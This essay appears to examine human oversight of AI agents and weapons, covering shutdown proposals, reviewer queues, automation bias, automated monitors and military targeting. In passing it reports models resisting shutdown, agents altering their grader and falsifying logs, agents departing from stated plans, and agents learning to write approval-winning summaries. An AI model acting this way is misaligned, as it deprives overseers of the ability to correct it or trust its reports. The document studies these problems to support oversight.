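Vigilance is hard to establish because a company has to know what the reviewer would have done in cases that never came up. Obedience is easier to test, since the company can press the stop button. The system can also weaken the reviewer's vigilance by hiding information, sending too many messages or acting too soon. For example, if an agent always obeys "stop" but finishes in ten seconds, the reviewer never has the chance to be vigilant.

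The four approaches make different assumptions about what the human knows and when:

| Approach | What the human has to know | When |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game | Whether the proposed action is good | Before it starts; the machine waits |
| Safe interruptibility | When to interrupt, which the theory takes as given | Each time, while interrupting still helps |
| Corrigibility | That the system or its goals need correcting | While the button still works and the harm is preventable |
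| Shutdown instructability | Whether continuing would be worse than shutting down | At the moment when a request can still take effect |

These proposals give a system reasons to accept an intervention, or define what accepting one means, but none of them provides a way for people to find out in time that they should intervene.

### What developers ask of their models

Companies that build AI models have started to write down how the models should respond to a shutdown. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, says Claude models should not undermine the ability of the people legitimately in charge to correct, retrain or shut them down. A model may object openly, but it shouldn't resist by lying, committing sabotage or copying itself elsewhere. If a request to pause really comes from Anthropic, the model should comply and state any disagreement.

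Anthropic doesn't want stopping to depend on whether the model finds the request convincing, because training may have given the model mistaken values without anyone noticing. This addresses the weakness of the off-switch game, where a machine that is sure it is right gains nothing by deferring. Anthropic's constitution also treats stopping as generally safer than acting. That is usually true in a conversation, but less so for an agent halfway through a batch of payments.

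The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which has since been revised, tell models not to adopt goals of their own, such as preserving themselves, evading shutdown or gathering resources. When a model works independently, the scope agreed with the user must include a time or condition at which all work ends unless someone renews it. A time limit ensures that a forgotten agent eventually stops even if nobody sends a command.

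Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* (2022) requires developers to design a system so that those responsible for overseeing it can understand when and how to override or interrupt it. The design must also let them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

In experiments, some models have resisted shutdown even when told to allow it. A company that requires its agent to stop when asked should therefore also make sure the bank can refuse the agent's payments without the agent's help.

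## Keeping reviewers able to judge when decisions are many

Twenty minutes is enough for a three-minute review if the reviewer has only one case, but may not be if several others came in first. In the earlier false-alarm example, the queue grew because alarms arrived faster than one person could handle them. Long waits can build up even when the reviewer is fast enough on average.

### How the queue grows

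Suppose a reviewer needs 3 minutes a case on average, and so can judge 20 an hour. The simplest standard model of such a queue is M/M/1. Each M stands for "memoryless": the time since the last case arrived is no help in predicting the next one, and the time a review has already taken is no help in predicting when it will end. The 1 is the number of reviewers. If λ cases arrive per hour and the reviewer can judge μ per hour, then in the long run:

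> average time from arrival to verdict = 1 / (μ − λ)

The share of verdicts that take longer than a time *t* is exp(−(μ − λ)*t*), so the 95th percentile is about three times the average.

| Cases per hour | Average time to a verdict | 95th percentile | Verdicts that take over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 min | 18 min | 1% |
| 15 | 12 min | 36 min | 8% |
| 18 | 30 min | 90 min | 37% |
| 19 | 60 min | 180 min | 61% |

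When the number of cases arriving each hour rises from 15 to 19, the average wait becomes five times as long. At 20 or more an hour, the backlog grows without limit.

The waits are so long because a busy reviewer has little spare time to catch up. Suppose one difficult case takes 15 minutes. If cases arrive at 15 an hour, about four more arrive in the meantime, and the reviewer clears that backlog in about 45 minutes. At 19 an hour, nearly five arrive, but the reviewer can shorten the queue by only one case an hour and needs almost five hours to catch up.

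Delays in real queues can be shorter or longer than in the model. A reviewer who starts each morning with an empty queue won't reach the 60-minute average in one shift, and if every review took exactly 3 minutes, the average at 19 cases an hour would be about 32 minutes. Delays are longer when agents submit work in bursts. Adding a second reviewer to the same queue cuts the average from 60 minutes to less than 4.

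A single reviewer can achieve almost as much by hurrying. If reviews take 2 minutes instead of 3, the average time to a verdict at 19 cases an hour falls to about five and a half minutes. A manager who tracks only waiting times will see an improvement even if the reviewer has stopped reading the invoices.

### Attention over a long session

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people supervise reliable machines badly. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi summarize the main irony in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the more a system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness fade, so the operator is least prepared when the system most needs help. Bainbridge also noted that even highly motivated people can watch for a rare event for only about half an hour.

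People who review many requests may miss even clearly dangerous ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its users by default to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

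Anthropic used these results to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Part of the decline may also have occurred because people who click through quickly see more requests and so were more likely to reach the fiftieth. But even at the early rate, five out of six dangerous commands got through.

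### Automation bias

An alert reviewer can still accept a wrong answer because a machine suggested it. Researchers in Beijing measured this tendency, called automation bias, in 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals who looked for torn knee ligaments in 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read all the scans twice, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without, at least 14 days apart and in random order. The researchers had shown them examples of the AI's mistakes and warned them not to rely on it completely.

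With the AI, clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 percent, and their average reading time fell from 14.0 to 9.4 seconds. Across the 8,000 readings, the AI corrected 833 wrong diagnoses. In 132 readings, a clinician who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing the AI's wrong answer. These made up 45.5 percent of all the mistakes clinicians made when using the AI.

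A veto matters only when the AI is wrong. In those cases, the published proportions imply that the clinicians were right about 77 percent of the time without the AI and 67 percent with it. Clinicians who had been right alone gave the wrong answer with the AI about a quarter of the time. Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency between two readings of the same scan. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them.

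Other experiments found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes one in which 27 radiologists read mammograms. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8 percent among the least experienced radiologists, 24.8 percent among the moderately experienced and 45.5 percent among the most experienced.

Explanations may not solve the problem. RSNA, a society of radiologists, reported an experiment in which an AI gave physicians advice with one of two kinds of explanation. Local explanations pointed to parts of the image, while global ones described how the AI reaches its decisions in general. When the advice was wrong, physicians were right 23.6 percent of the time with local explanations and 26.1 percent with global ones. When the advice was right, physicians were right 92.8 percent of the time with local explanations and 85.3 percent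 with global ones. Local explanations also made physicians trust the AI more quickly, whether or not its advice was right.

In an experiment on selecting job applicants, *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* found that how thoroughly people checked the AI's suggestions affected the quality of their decisions. A company that wants thorough checks therefore has to give reviewers time for them, and a long queue of decisions leaves less time for each one.

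### Whether skills fade

Reviewers may also lose the ability to do the work themselves, and with it the ability to recognize bad work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out such growths. The AI was on or off depending on the date, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after the doctors had got used to it.

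The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before, and in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations without AI in the three months after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study was observational, so AI may not have caused all of the drop. The doctors were also busier in the later period, which included 1,382 examinations, counting those done with AI, up from 795. Fatigue, rather than lost skill, may have caused some of the missed adenomas. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warning against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

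Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in a newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2 percent after they stopped, a difference that chance could easily explain. The seven less experienced doctors found such polyps more often while they had the AI, but showed no lasting gain or loss once the results were adjusted for differences between patients.

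The Norwegian result is compatible with a small loss of skill, but it makes a loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely for the experienced doctors. The comparison is rough because the studies counted different growths and used different AI systems. The Polish doctors also switched between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors lost it permanently. People may search less carefully when they are used to having help on other days. Skill loss after a few months is therefore a reasonable worry but not an established effect, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for automation bias.

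### How people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people use agents outside experiments. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By about 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

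Anthropic concluded that experienced users still supervised the agent but did so differently. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, read the same figures less favourably, stressing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

An interruption is not necessarily a veto. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32 percent, and interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more input. Claude Code also asked for approval by default, so some users may have taken time to find the setting that turns these requests off.

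Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built. Only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But if a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, that rate would leave 800 to review. At 3 minutes each, the reviews would take 40 hours, or eight hours without a break for each of five people.

A Claude model classified these actions from their context, without access to what the customer's software did next. It couldn't reliably distinguish real actions from tests, and it sometimes marked human involvement where there was none. All the data came from one company's models, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test the work before releasing it. The share of irreversible actions could be much higher for an agent that pays suppliers.

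Since then, users seem to have moved further away from approving each step. Anthropic reported that by August 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. Users approved 97 percent of the requests they did see but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent showed them. That month, Anthropic began making the automatic check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

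### Stepping back from each decision

In February Anthropic argued that oversight depends on people "being in a position to intervene when it matters" and doesn't require them to approve every action. It advised regulators against requiring such approval, which it said would cause friction without necessarily improving safety. Mitchell and colleagues believe that working with agents, including overseeing them, erodes the abilities people need to intervene.

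What it takes to be in a position to intervene is clearer from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They propose four conditions for an effective overseer:

- **Causal power:** the person can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
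- **Self-control:** the person can decide on an action and carry it out, which someone too tired or bored to pay attention may not manage.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to do the job properly.

A rising interruption rate shows that users have causal power and sometimes use it, but not whether they understand what the agent is doing or notice the rare action that matters. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, suggests that they may not. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The 39 percent rejection rate suggests that people do scrutinize plans, but Oota and colleagues found that agents often depart from the plans they state.

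Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor review could make agents harder to review. If a developer trains an agent to win approval, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent will learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends this.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act partway through a plan. The difference is real, but it doesn't prove that people can't learn. Much of their evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, or from developers' own accounts, and they call for more research on people who oversee agents.

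Both sides have reason to reject routine approval of every step, and the tester study supports them. It doesn't settle their disagreement, because it tested people who were answering requests, not people who had stepped back to monitor. To test whether stepping back works, researchers would have to plant errors in the work of agents running without approvals and count how many their experienced users catch. The evidence is good enough to justify abandoning step-by-step approval, but until someone runs that test, we can't assume that users who abandon it will intervene in time. The assumption is especially doubtful in fields such as finance, where Anthropic itself notes that checking an agent's work may take considerable effort.

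### Fewer and better-chosen requests

The most effective way to shorten the queue is to send reviewers fewer cases. Giving a reviewer 10 cases an hour instead of 19 cuts the average time to a verdict from 60 minutes to 6 and leaves half of the reviewer's time free for difficult cases.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded two exercises with 41 student answers each, less than 15 seconds per answer. Nobody selected which answers the experts should check, and they often tried to check them all, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they concentrated on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer the AI was likely to misjudge.

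Software can make that selection. Cursor, which sells a programming tool, reports that about 7 percent of chats in its automatic review mode lead to at least one interruption, compared with roughly 40 percent previously at some business customers. This shows that people receive fewer requests, but not that the software picks the right ones to send them.

A reviewer who sees only what a filter flags can't stop the bad actions it misses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the automatic filter wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. If a company sent everything such a filter flagged to a reviewer who caught 90 percent of the bad actions among them, the two together would stop about 75 percent of all bad actions. That is far better than the 13.6 percent the testers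 managed, but even a perfect reviewer could not raise it above 83 percent.

The Beijing researchers proposed hiding the AI's advice from the clinician in cases where it was more likely to mislead than to help. They estimated that this would reduce automation bias by 41.7 percent. The figure comes from a simulation that reused the clinicians' earlier answers, so it assumes that they would judge a case with hidden advice exactly as they had without AI. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence*, explored a similar approach for patient groups where the AI's predictions are less accurate. Hiding the AI's output suits advice better than vetoes, because a reviewer who has to approve an agent's payment must at some point see it.

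### An independent view of the case

A reviewer who reads the agent's reasons first may judge how good they sound rather than the decision itself. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that making people think through a case for themselves partly reduces the influence of the AI's answer, although people like such systems less.

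Anthropic took the same precaution with its software reviewer. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. It did worse on the engineers' test set when they included the agent's messages and the results of its actions. A company could use the same design for human reviewers, though people may not respond as software does. A payments reviewer, for example, would see the invoice, the order and the supplier's bank details straight from the company's records, decide whether to pay, and only then read the agent's reasons.

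Judging cases independently takes time. If it lengthens the average review from 3 minutes to 4, a reviewer can judge only 15 cases an hour. If 15 cases also arrive each hour, the average wait, which was 12 minutes, keeps growing as the backlog builds. A company that wants independent judgements therefore has to reduce the number of cases first or hire more reviewers.

### Planted errors and rotation

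If one payment in 1,000 is bad, a reviewer who checks 120 a day sees a bad one about every eight working days. That is too rare to keep the reviewer alert, or for a manager to notice that the reviewer has stopped looking. A company can plant known errors among the real cases and record how many the reviewer catches. With two planted errors a day, the reviewer has a reason to expect something wrong every day. The payment software must block every planted payment, even if the reviewer approves it.

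Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss errors a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to rate staff, and that people may start to aim to score well on the measure. If planted invoices all have the same odd layout, reviewers will learn to spot the layout and may still miss a real fraud.

Rotation and enforced breaks address tiredness directly. The fall from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's tester study is a reason to try shorter sessions, but Anthropic reports no test of whether a break restores attention. Mitchell and colleagues also want people to do the underlying task regularly without AI, so that someone in the company still knows how. Given the conflicting colonoscopy results, this is a precaution, but checking invoices by hand for an afternoon a month is a small commitment.

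Changing reviewers in the middle of a case can cause them to miss a pattern. If an agent's suspicious behaviour is spread over three days and a different reviewer works each day, each may see only a part that looks harmless. The company should therefore change reviewers between cases if possible, and otherwise have each reviewer pass notes to the next.

### Authority to say no

A reviewer who can detect a bad payment may still approve it to avoid trouble. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who has to check an AI's recommendations for unfairness but is also responsible for inviting only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable. Similarly, a payments reviewer whose bonus depends on invoices cleared per hour loses money by making a telephone call to check one. Mitchell and colleagues would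 separate roles so that nobody who benefits from an approval decides on it, and would drop targets that reward volume.

Sterz and colleagues expect people who must justify their decisions to pay more attention. But if a reviewer has to file a report after every veto and nothing after an approval, approving a doubtful case becomes easier than stopping it. These arguments come from psychology and job design, and no experiment has yet tested them on people who review AI agents. Still, the company can address the problem with little effort by asking for a one-line reason for approvals and vetoes alike, and by treating vetoes that turn out to be unnecessary as a normal part of checking.

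## Decisions made faster than people can follow

Some harms arrive within seconds and get worse with waiting, as when an aircraft is running out of runway. A person has no time to veto a decision in these cases, however good the warning is, whereas a company can hold a payment for 40 minutes. Whoever is responsible for such a fast activity has to let a machine decide, slow the whole activity down, or do without the machine.

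### Who should abort a takeoff

In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) analysed what should happen when an engine seems to fail during takeoff. Below the takeoff's decision speed, V1, the pilot should abort. From V1 onwards, the aircraft may be unable to stop on the runway, so the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and begin to slow down.

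Under the principle of human-centred automation, the pilot always has the final say. Inagaki tested this principle with a probabilistic model in which the sensor sometimes raises a false alarm, the pilot may misread the situation or hesitate, and the loss from a wrong or late decision depends on the circumstances. Inagaki used the model to compare the expected losses after an alert when the pilot decides and when the computer does.

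To illustrate the comparison with invented figures, suppose 90 of every 100 alerts are real. The computer aborts after every alert, so 10 of its aborts are needless. The pilot recognises all 10 false alarms but reacts too late to 9 of the 90 real failures.

| | Far below V1 | Almost at V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one needless abort | 1 | 5 |
| Cost of one late decision | 0.5 | 50 |
| Total cost if the computer decides | 10 | 50 |
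| Total cost if the pilot decides | 4.5 | 450 |

At low speed there is plenty of runway left, so hesitation costs little and the pilot's better judgement wins. Near V1 the same hesitation can send the aircraft off the end of the runway. In general, the computer should decide if:

> share of alerts that are real × share of those the pilot answers late × cost of a late decision > share of alerts that are false × cost of a needless abort

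With these figures, that happens once a late decision costs about 1.1 times as much as a needless abort.

Inagaki proved that, under the model's assumptions, neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should decide when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, who should decide depends on the situation.

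An "Engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, and pilots sometimes misjudge which applies. A display could show "Go" or "Abort" instead, leaving the pilot in charge. But in experiments by Inagaki and two colleagues, better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as shifting authority between person and computer did.

The argument works for takeoffs because engineers can estimate how often the sensor is wrong, how often pilots hesitate and how bad an overrun would be. The computer has only two options, and people have agreed beforehand when each is right. When nobody knows the error rates, or people disagree about how bad each mistake would be, the formula can't produce an answer.

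### Collision avoidance

Collision avoidance systems differ in how much authority they have. TCAS, which warns airline pilots about other aircraft, works out an escape manoeuvre and announces it, for example as "climb, climb, climb". Pilots are supposed to start the manoeuvre within 5 seconds. As Inagaki described it in 2003, TCAS could not move the controls itself, and pilots could disregard its advice if they were sure it was wrong. TCAS did the slow work of assessing the situation and choosing a response, but if the pilots did nothing, the aircraft stayed on course for a collision.

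Auto GCAS, which keeps combat aircraft from flying into the ground, instead takes control when the pilot doesn't respond. It first warns the pilot to pull up and flies the escape itself only if the pilot doesn't, so it can save even a pilot who has fainted. An unnecessary pull-up usually does little harm, while failing to pull up when necessary kills the pilot, so the formula favours letting the machine act.

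Inagaki also discusses two crashes that show a possible benefit and a possible danger of giving machines authority. Near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 responded immediately to a ground warning but forgot to retract the speed brakes they had extended earlier. If the aircraft had retracted them automatically, it could have cleared the ground. At Nagoya, Japan, in 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300 accidentally told the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb, then tried to land anyway without properly cancelling the command. The computer treated the pilot's movements as a disturbance and opposed them with more force, the pilot pushed harder in response, and the aircraft crashed. A machine with authority to act therefore needs to let people take back control in a way they can manage under stress.

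### The case for forbidding or slowing autonomous weapons

A mistaken missile launch can kill people, whereas a mistaken pull-up only wastes a little fuel. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Sensors trigger the attack when something matches a general profile, such as the shape or heat of a tank. Mines and some ship defences against missiles fit this definition.

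ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) derives the restrictions from the existing laws of war, which require people to judge whether each attack is lawful. The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. A commander who wants to obey the law must therefore judge every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active, allowing for changes in circumstances. That is possible only if the weapon can do very little, such as watch an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes rather than roam a city for a week.

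On this basis, the ICRC would ban autonomous weapons whose behaviour people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It would also ban those that target people, whose legal protection can change within moments, for example when a soldier surrenders. For all other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target and on the duration, scale and area of operation. It would allow them only where there are no civilians, and would require effective supervision with the ability to intervene in time and deactivate the weapon.

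In an earlier submission to the UN talks, the ICRC (2019) called supervision, intervention and deactivation "absolute minimum requirements". Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that designers may have to make autonomous weapons run slowly enough for people to keep up, and that human input at earlier stages can't replace control while the weapon is in use.

These demands are closer to current practice than they may sound. According to the ICRC, armed forces use most autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, and almost all have an operator who watches in real time and can intervene. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), an earlier version of the same paper, warns that militaries are moving away from these limits by adding AI to targeting, developing swarms and widening the range of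 targets.

The position is weakest for defences that must fire almost instantly. When a system intercepts a rocket within a fraction of a second, an operator can't intervene in time. The only useful human decision is whether to have the system switched on beforehand.

### A five-second minimum

A milder proposal is to set a minimum time for the decision. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls on the US Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. It describes an imaginary naval officer who sees that a targeting system is 94 percent confident a boat is hostile. She has time to read the number, but she approves the strike without time to ask what accounts for the other 6 percent or whether the radio signal really comes from the boat in the picture.

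The group takes its figure mainly from studies of drivers taking over from automated cars. It reports that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of the situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. It bases the upper limit on research in which combat identification got much worse when information about positions was about ten seconds old. The rule would exempt defences against incoming rockets and missiles, and commanders could waive it.

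Five seconds is almost twice the average takeover time in the driving studies, but drivers only have to respond to what they can see in front of them. The officer has to compare satellite images, radio signals and past movements. In five seconds she might notice that something is odd, but she would hardly have time to find out what. The upper limit is also doubtful, because the research measured the effect of old information, which isn't a problem for an operator who spends ten seconds studying a live picture. The group presents five seconds as a minimum that commanders can raise, and it rules out only the most hopeless cases.

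### The case for control by design

Michael Santoro, a management professor who writes on AI governance, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that human override is least reliable where the stakes are highest. Soldiers in combat are under great stress and have little time or information. He says a well-designed system can balance risks consistently, and last-minute overrides can't reliably make up for poor design.

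In Santoro's example, intelligence links a threat to a white van, and soldiers then see a white van. People usually say the decision needs human judgement because it depends on cues such as how the van moves and what it is near. Santoro replies that a model can also use any cues regular enough to guide a soldier, and that if the situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, an exhausted soldier is unlikely to do better.

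The choice also involves a trade-off that no soldier should have to settle on the spot. Let *M* be the harm from letting a real attacker go and *C* the harm from killing innocent people. If *p* is the probability that the van is hostile, attacking does less expected harm only if:

> *p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*)

If *C* is nine times *M*, soldiers should attack only when they are more than 90 percent sure. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. A frightened soldier may weigh the harms equally at noon and unequally an hour later. Santoro wants military doctrine, rules of engagement and the people accountable for them to set this balance in advance.

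People would still watch the system during operations, but for signs of general failure, such as a drift in the kinds of target it attacks. The engineers who designed the system and the officials who bought it would also be responsible. As in military law today, the consequences would depend on whether someone made an honest mistake, was negligent or did wrong on purpose.

Santoro's argument is persuasive when the operator has "no more information than the system itself possesses", but sometimes a person knows more. If a soldier recognises the van as the local baker's, a veto adds information that no threshold contains. A threshold also works only if *p* is accurate, and a model that outputs 94 percent may be right far less often in a town unlike those it learned from. Enemies will try to cause such errors, and the 2025 ICRC paper lists hacking, spoofing and deception among the reasons autonomous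 weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime.

Watching for general failure is also slow. Suppose a fault raises the share of mistaken strikes from 1 to 5 percent. On average, it takes 60 strikes to produce three mistakes, and someone has to discover that each was a mistake, which may take days. This kind of monitoring can work for loan applications, because a bank can reconsider those it wrongly rejected, but it is too late to help people killed in the mistaken strikes.

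### The case for automated monitors

A third group would let software do the monitoring. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports the view that companies will soon run thousands of AI agents and that human approval isn't always the right safeguard. People would write the rules, and software would apply them as fast as the agents act.

The best argument for this is that it already works in some places. No person could have ordered the five-second pause in the Flash Crash in time, and an automatic limit could have stopped Knight Capital's faulty program almost at once. People can also keep making the slower decisions. The Aegis system on warships can run manually, automatically except that an operator must press the fire button, or fully automatically when an attack leaves no time to press it. According to Inagaki, a small set of rules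 determines which mode applies.

Someone still has to check the monitor. Using a second monitor for this doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to check that one. People can do the checking themselves, because they can take a week over it even though the monitor has to react in milliseconds. They can read the monitor's rules before it goes into service, and afterwards examine samples of what it blocked and what it let through.

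This works less well if the monitor shares the weaknesses of the system it watches. Suppose an agent makes a harmful decision in 1 percent of cases and the monitor misses 10 percent of those, so that one harmful decision gets through per 1,000 cases. If both rely on similar models and accept the same forged invoices, the monitor might miss 80 percent, and eight would get through. A simpler monitor that checks the payee against the company's own list of suppliers is more independent because it doesn't read the invoice.

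The agent must also be unable to interfere with the monitor. According to *Who Can Say No?*, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI in 2026 altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. The paper concludes that the record of an agent's actions should come from the monitor and never from the agent.

What the monitor is allowed to do also matters. If it can only pause trading or hold a payment, its mistakes usually do little harm and people can correct them, but if it can fire a weapon, a mistake can be as bad as the harm it was meant to prevent.

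### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing both crew of a British Tornado in March and the pilot of an American F/A-18 in April. Americans for Responsible Innovation uses the Tornado case to argue for a minimum decision time. In its brief account, the operator had less than ten seconds between detection of the target and impact, and was nominally in control but in practice "a witness".

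The case shows that formal authority can be worthless, but it is weak evidence for a five-second minimum. The operator had less than ten seconds, which may already have been more than the rule would guarantee. The group accepts that the case doesn't prove five seconds would have saved the crew. The proposed exemption for incoming missiles is also a problem, because the Patriot had wrongly classified the Tornado as one. If the exemption depended on the system's own classification, that error would have removed the operator's guaranteed five seconds.

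Santoro's argument fits the case better. The fault was in how the system classified targets, and the operator did not correct it. Deciding everything in advance would not have helped, because a fully automatic Patriot would have fired at the same aircraft. An automated monitor could have helped only if it had another way to recognise the Tornado, such as a reliable record of where friendly aircraft were flying.

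### Time pressure that people create themselves

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) separates two reasons why military decision-makers run out of time. Sometimes the situation itself leaves little time. For example, a nuclear missile usually arrives in less than 30 minutes, which no policy can change. In other cases, the organisation creates the pressure by expecting people to keep up with a machine.

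An AI system that detects a missile launch earlier can still leave the president less time to decide, because people have to check its warning. Even a system that is nearly always right can be wrong this time, it may make errors no person would make, and people often can't find out why it issued a warning. If the AI detects the launch three minutes earlier and checking the warning takes five minutes, the president has two minutes less than before.

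For the second kind, Amoroso and colleagues use press reports, based on anonymous sources, about Israeli targeting in Gaza. According to these reports, automation increased the number of potential targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. Reviewers felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. One source said that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a person the software had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was male. Amoroso and colleagues argue that such a practice breaks the legal duty to take precautions before an attack.

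If these accounts are accurate, a five-second minimum would have changed nothing, because the reviewers already took four times as long. No incoming missile forced them to hurry, so their commanders could have given them more time, hired more reviewers or stopped rewarding volume. Amoroso and colleagues recommend designing systems to slow people down when they make the most serious judgements, assigning responsibility clearly and training people to question the machine.

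### Targeting in the 2026 Iran war

Maven, an American targeting system made by Palantir that uses AI, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is an average of about one every 86 seconds. We can tell little from this rate about how carefully anyone checked the targets, because many people can work at once. Fifty reviewers sharing the work evenly would have had 72 minutes for each target, while five would have had about 7.

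One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Much about the cause is still in doubt. Newsweek describes press reports that cite American officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a human makes the final decision but did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

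Nobody has established publicly whether AI chose the school as a target or how long a person spent reviewing it. The reported causes would also call for different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, more time would have helped only if a reviewer had used it to find newer images. Software could have done part of that check by rejecting any target whose images were older than a set limit. If someone gave a warning and others ignored it, there was enough time, but the person who objected lacked the authority to stop the strike.

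### Whether a delay helps a rival

The most common objection to slowing weapons down is that an enemy won't do the same. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that a five-second minimum would put American forces at a disadvantage if China or Russia fields weapons that attack at machine speed. Amoroso and colleagues describe how the fear of falling behind already shapes military planning, with each side speeding up in response to the other.

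The group replies that American forces already face delays from slow networks and limited computing power, and that even fast systems such as Aegis and Patriot leave supervisors a few seconds. This is only a partial answer, because a deliberate delay adds to the existing ones, and five extra seconds can decide a fight between two ships that are both about to fire.

The objection is much weaker when the target can't shoot back. A building will usually still be there in an hour, so a commander loses little by taking that hour to check it. Most of the harm described in the Gaza and Minab reports came from strikes like these. A rule could therefore require long reviews for planned strikes and short ones, or none, for defence against an attack in progress. It would still need to prevent commanders from calling every strike urgent.

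### American policy and the UN talks

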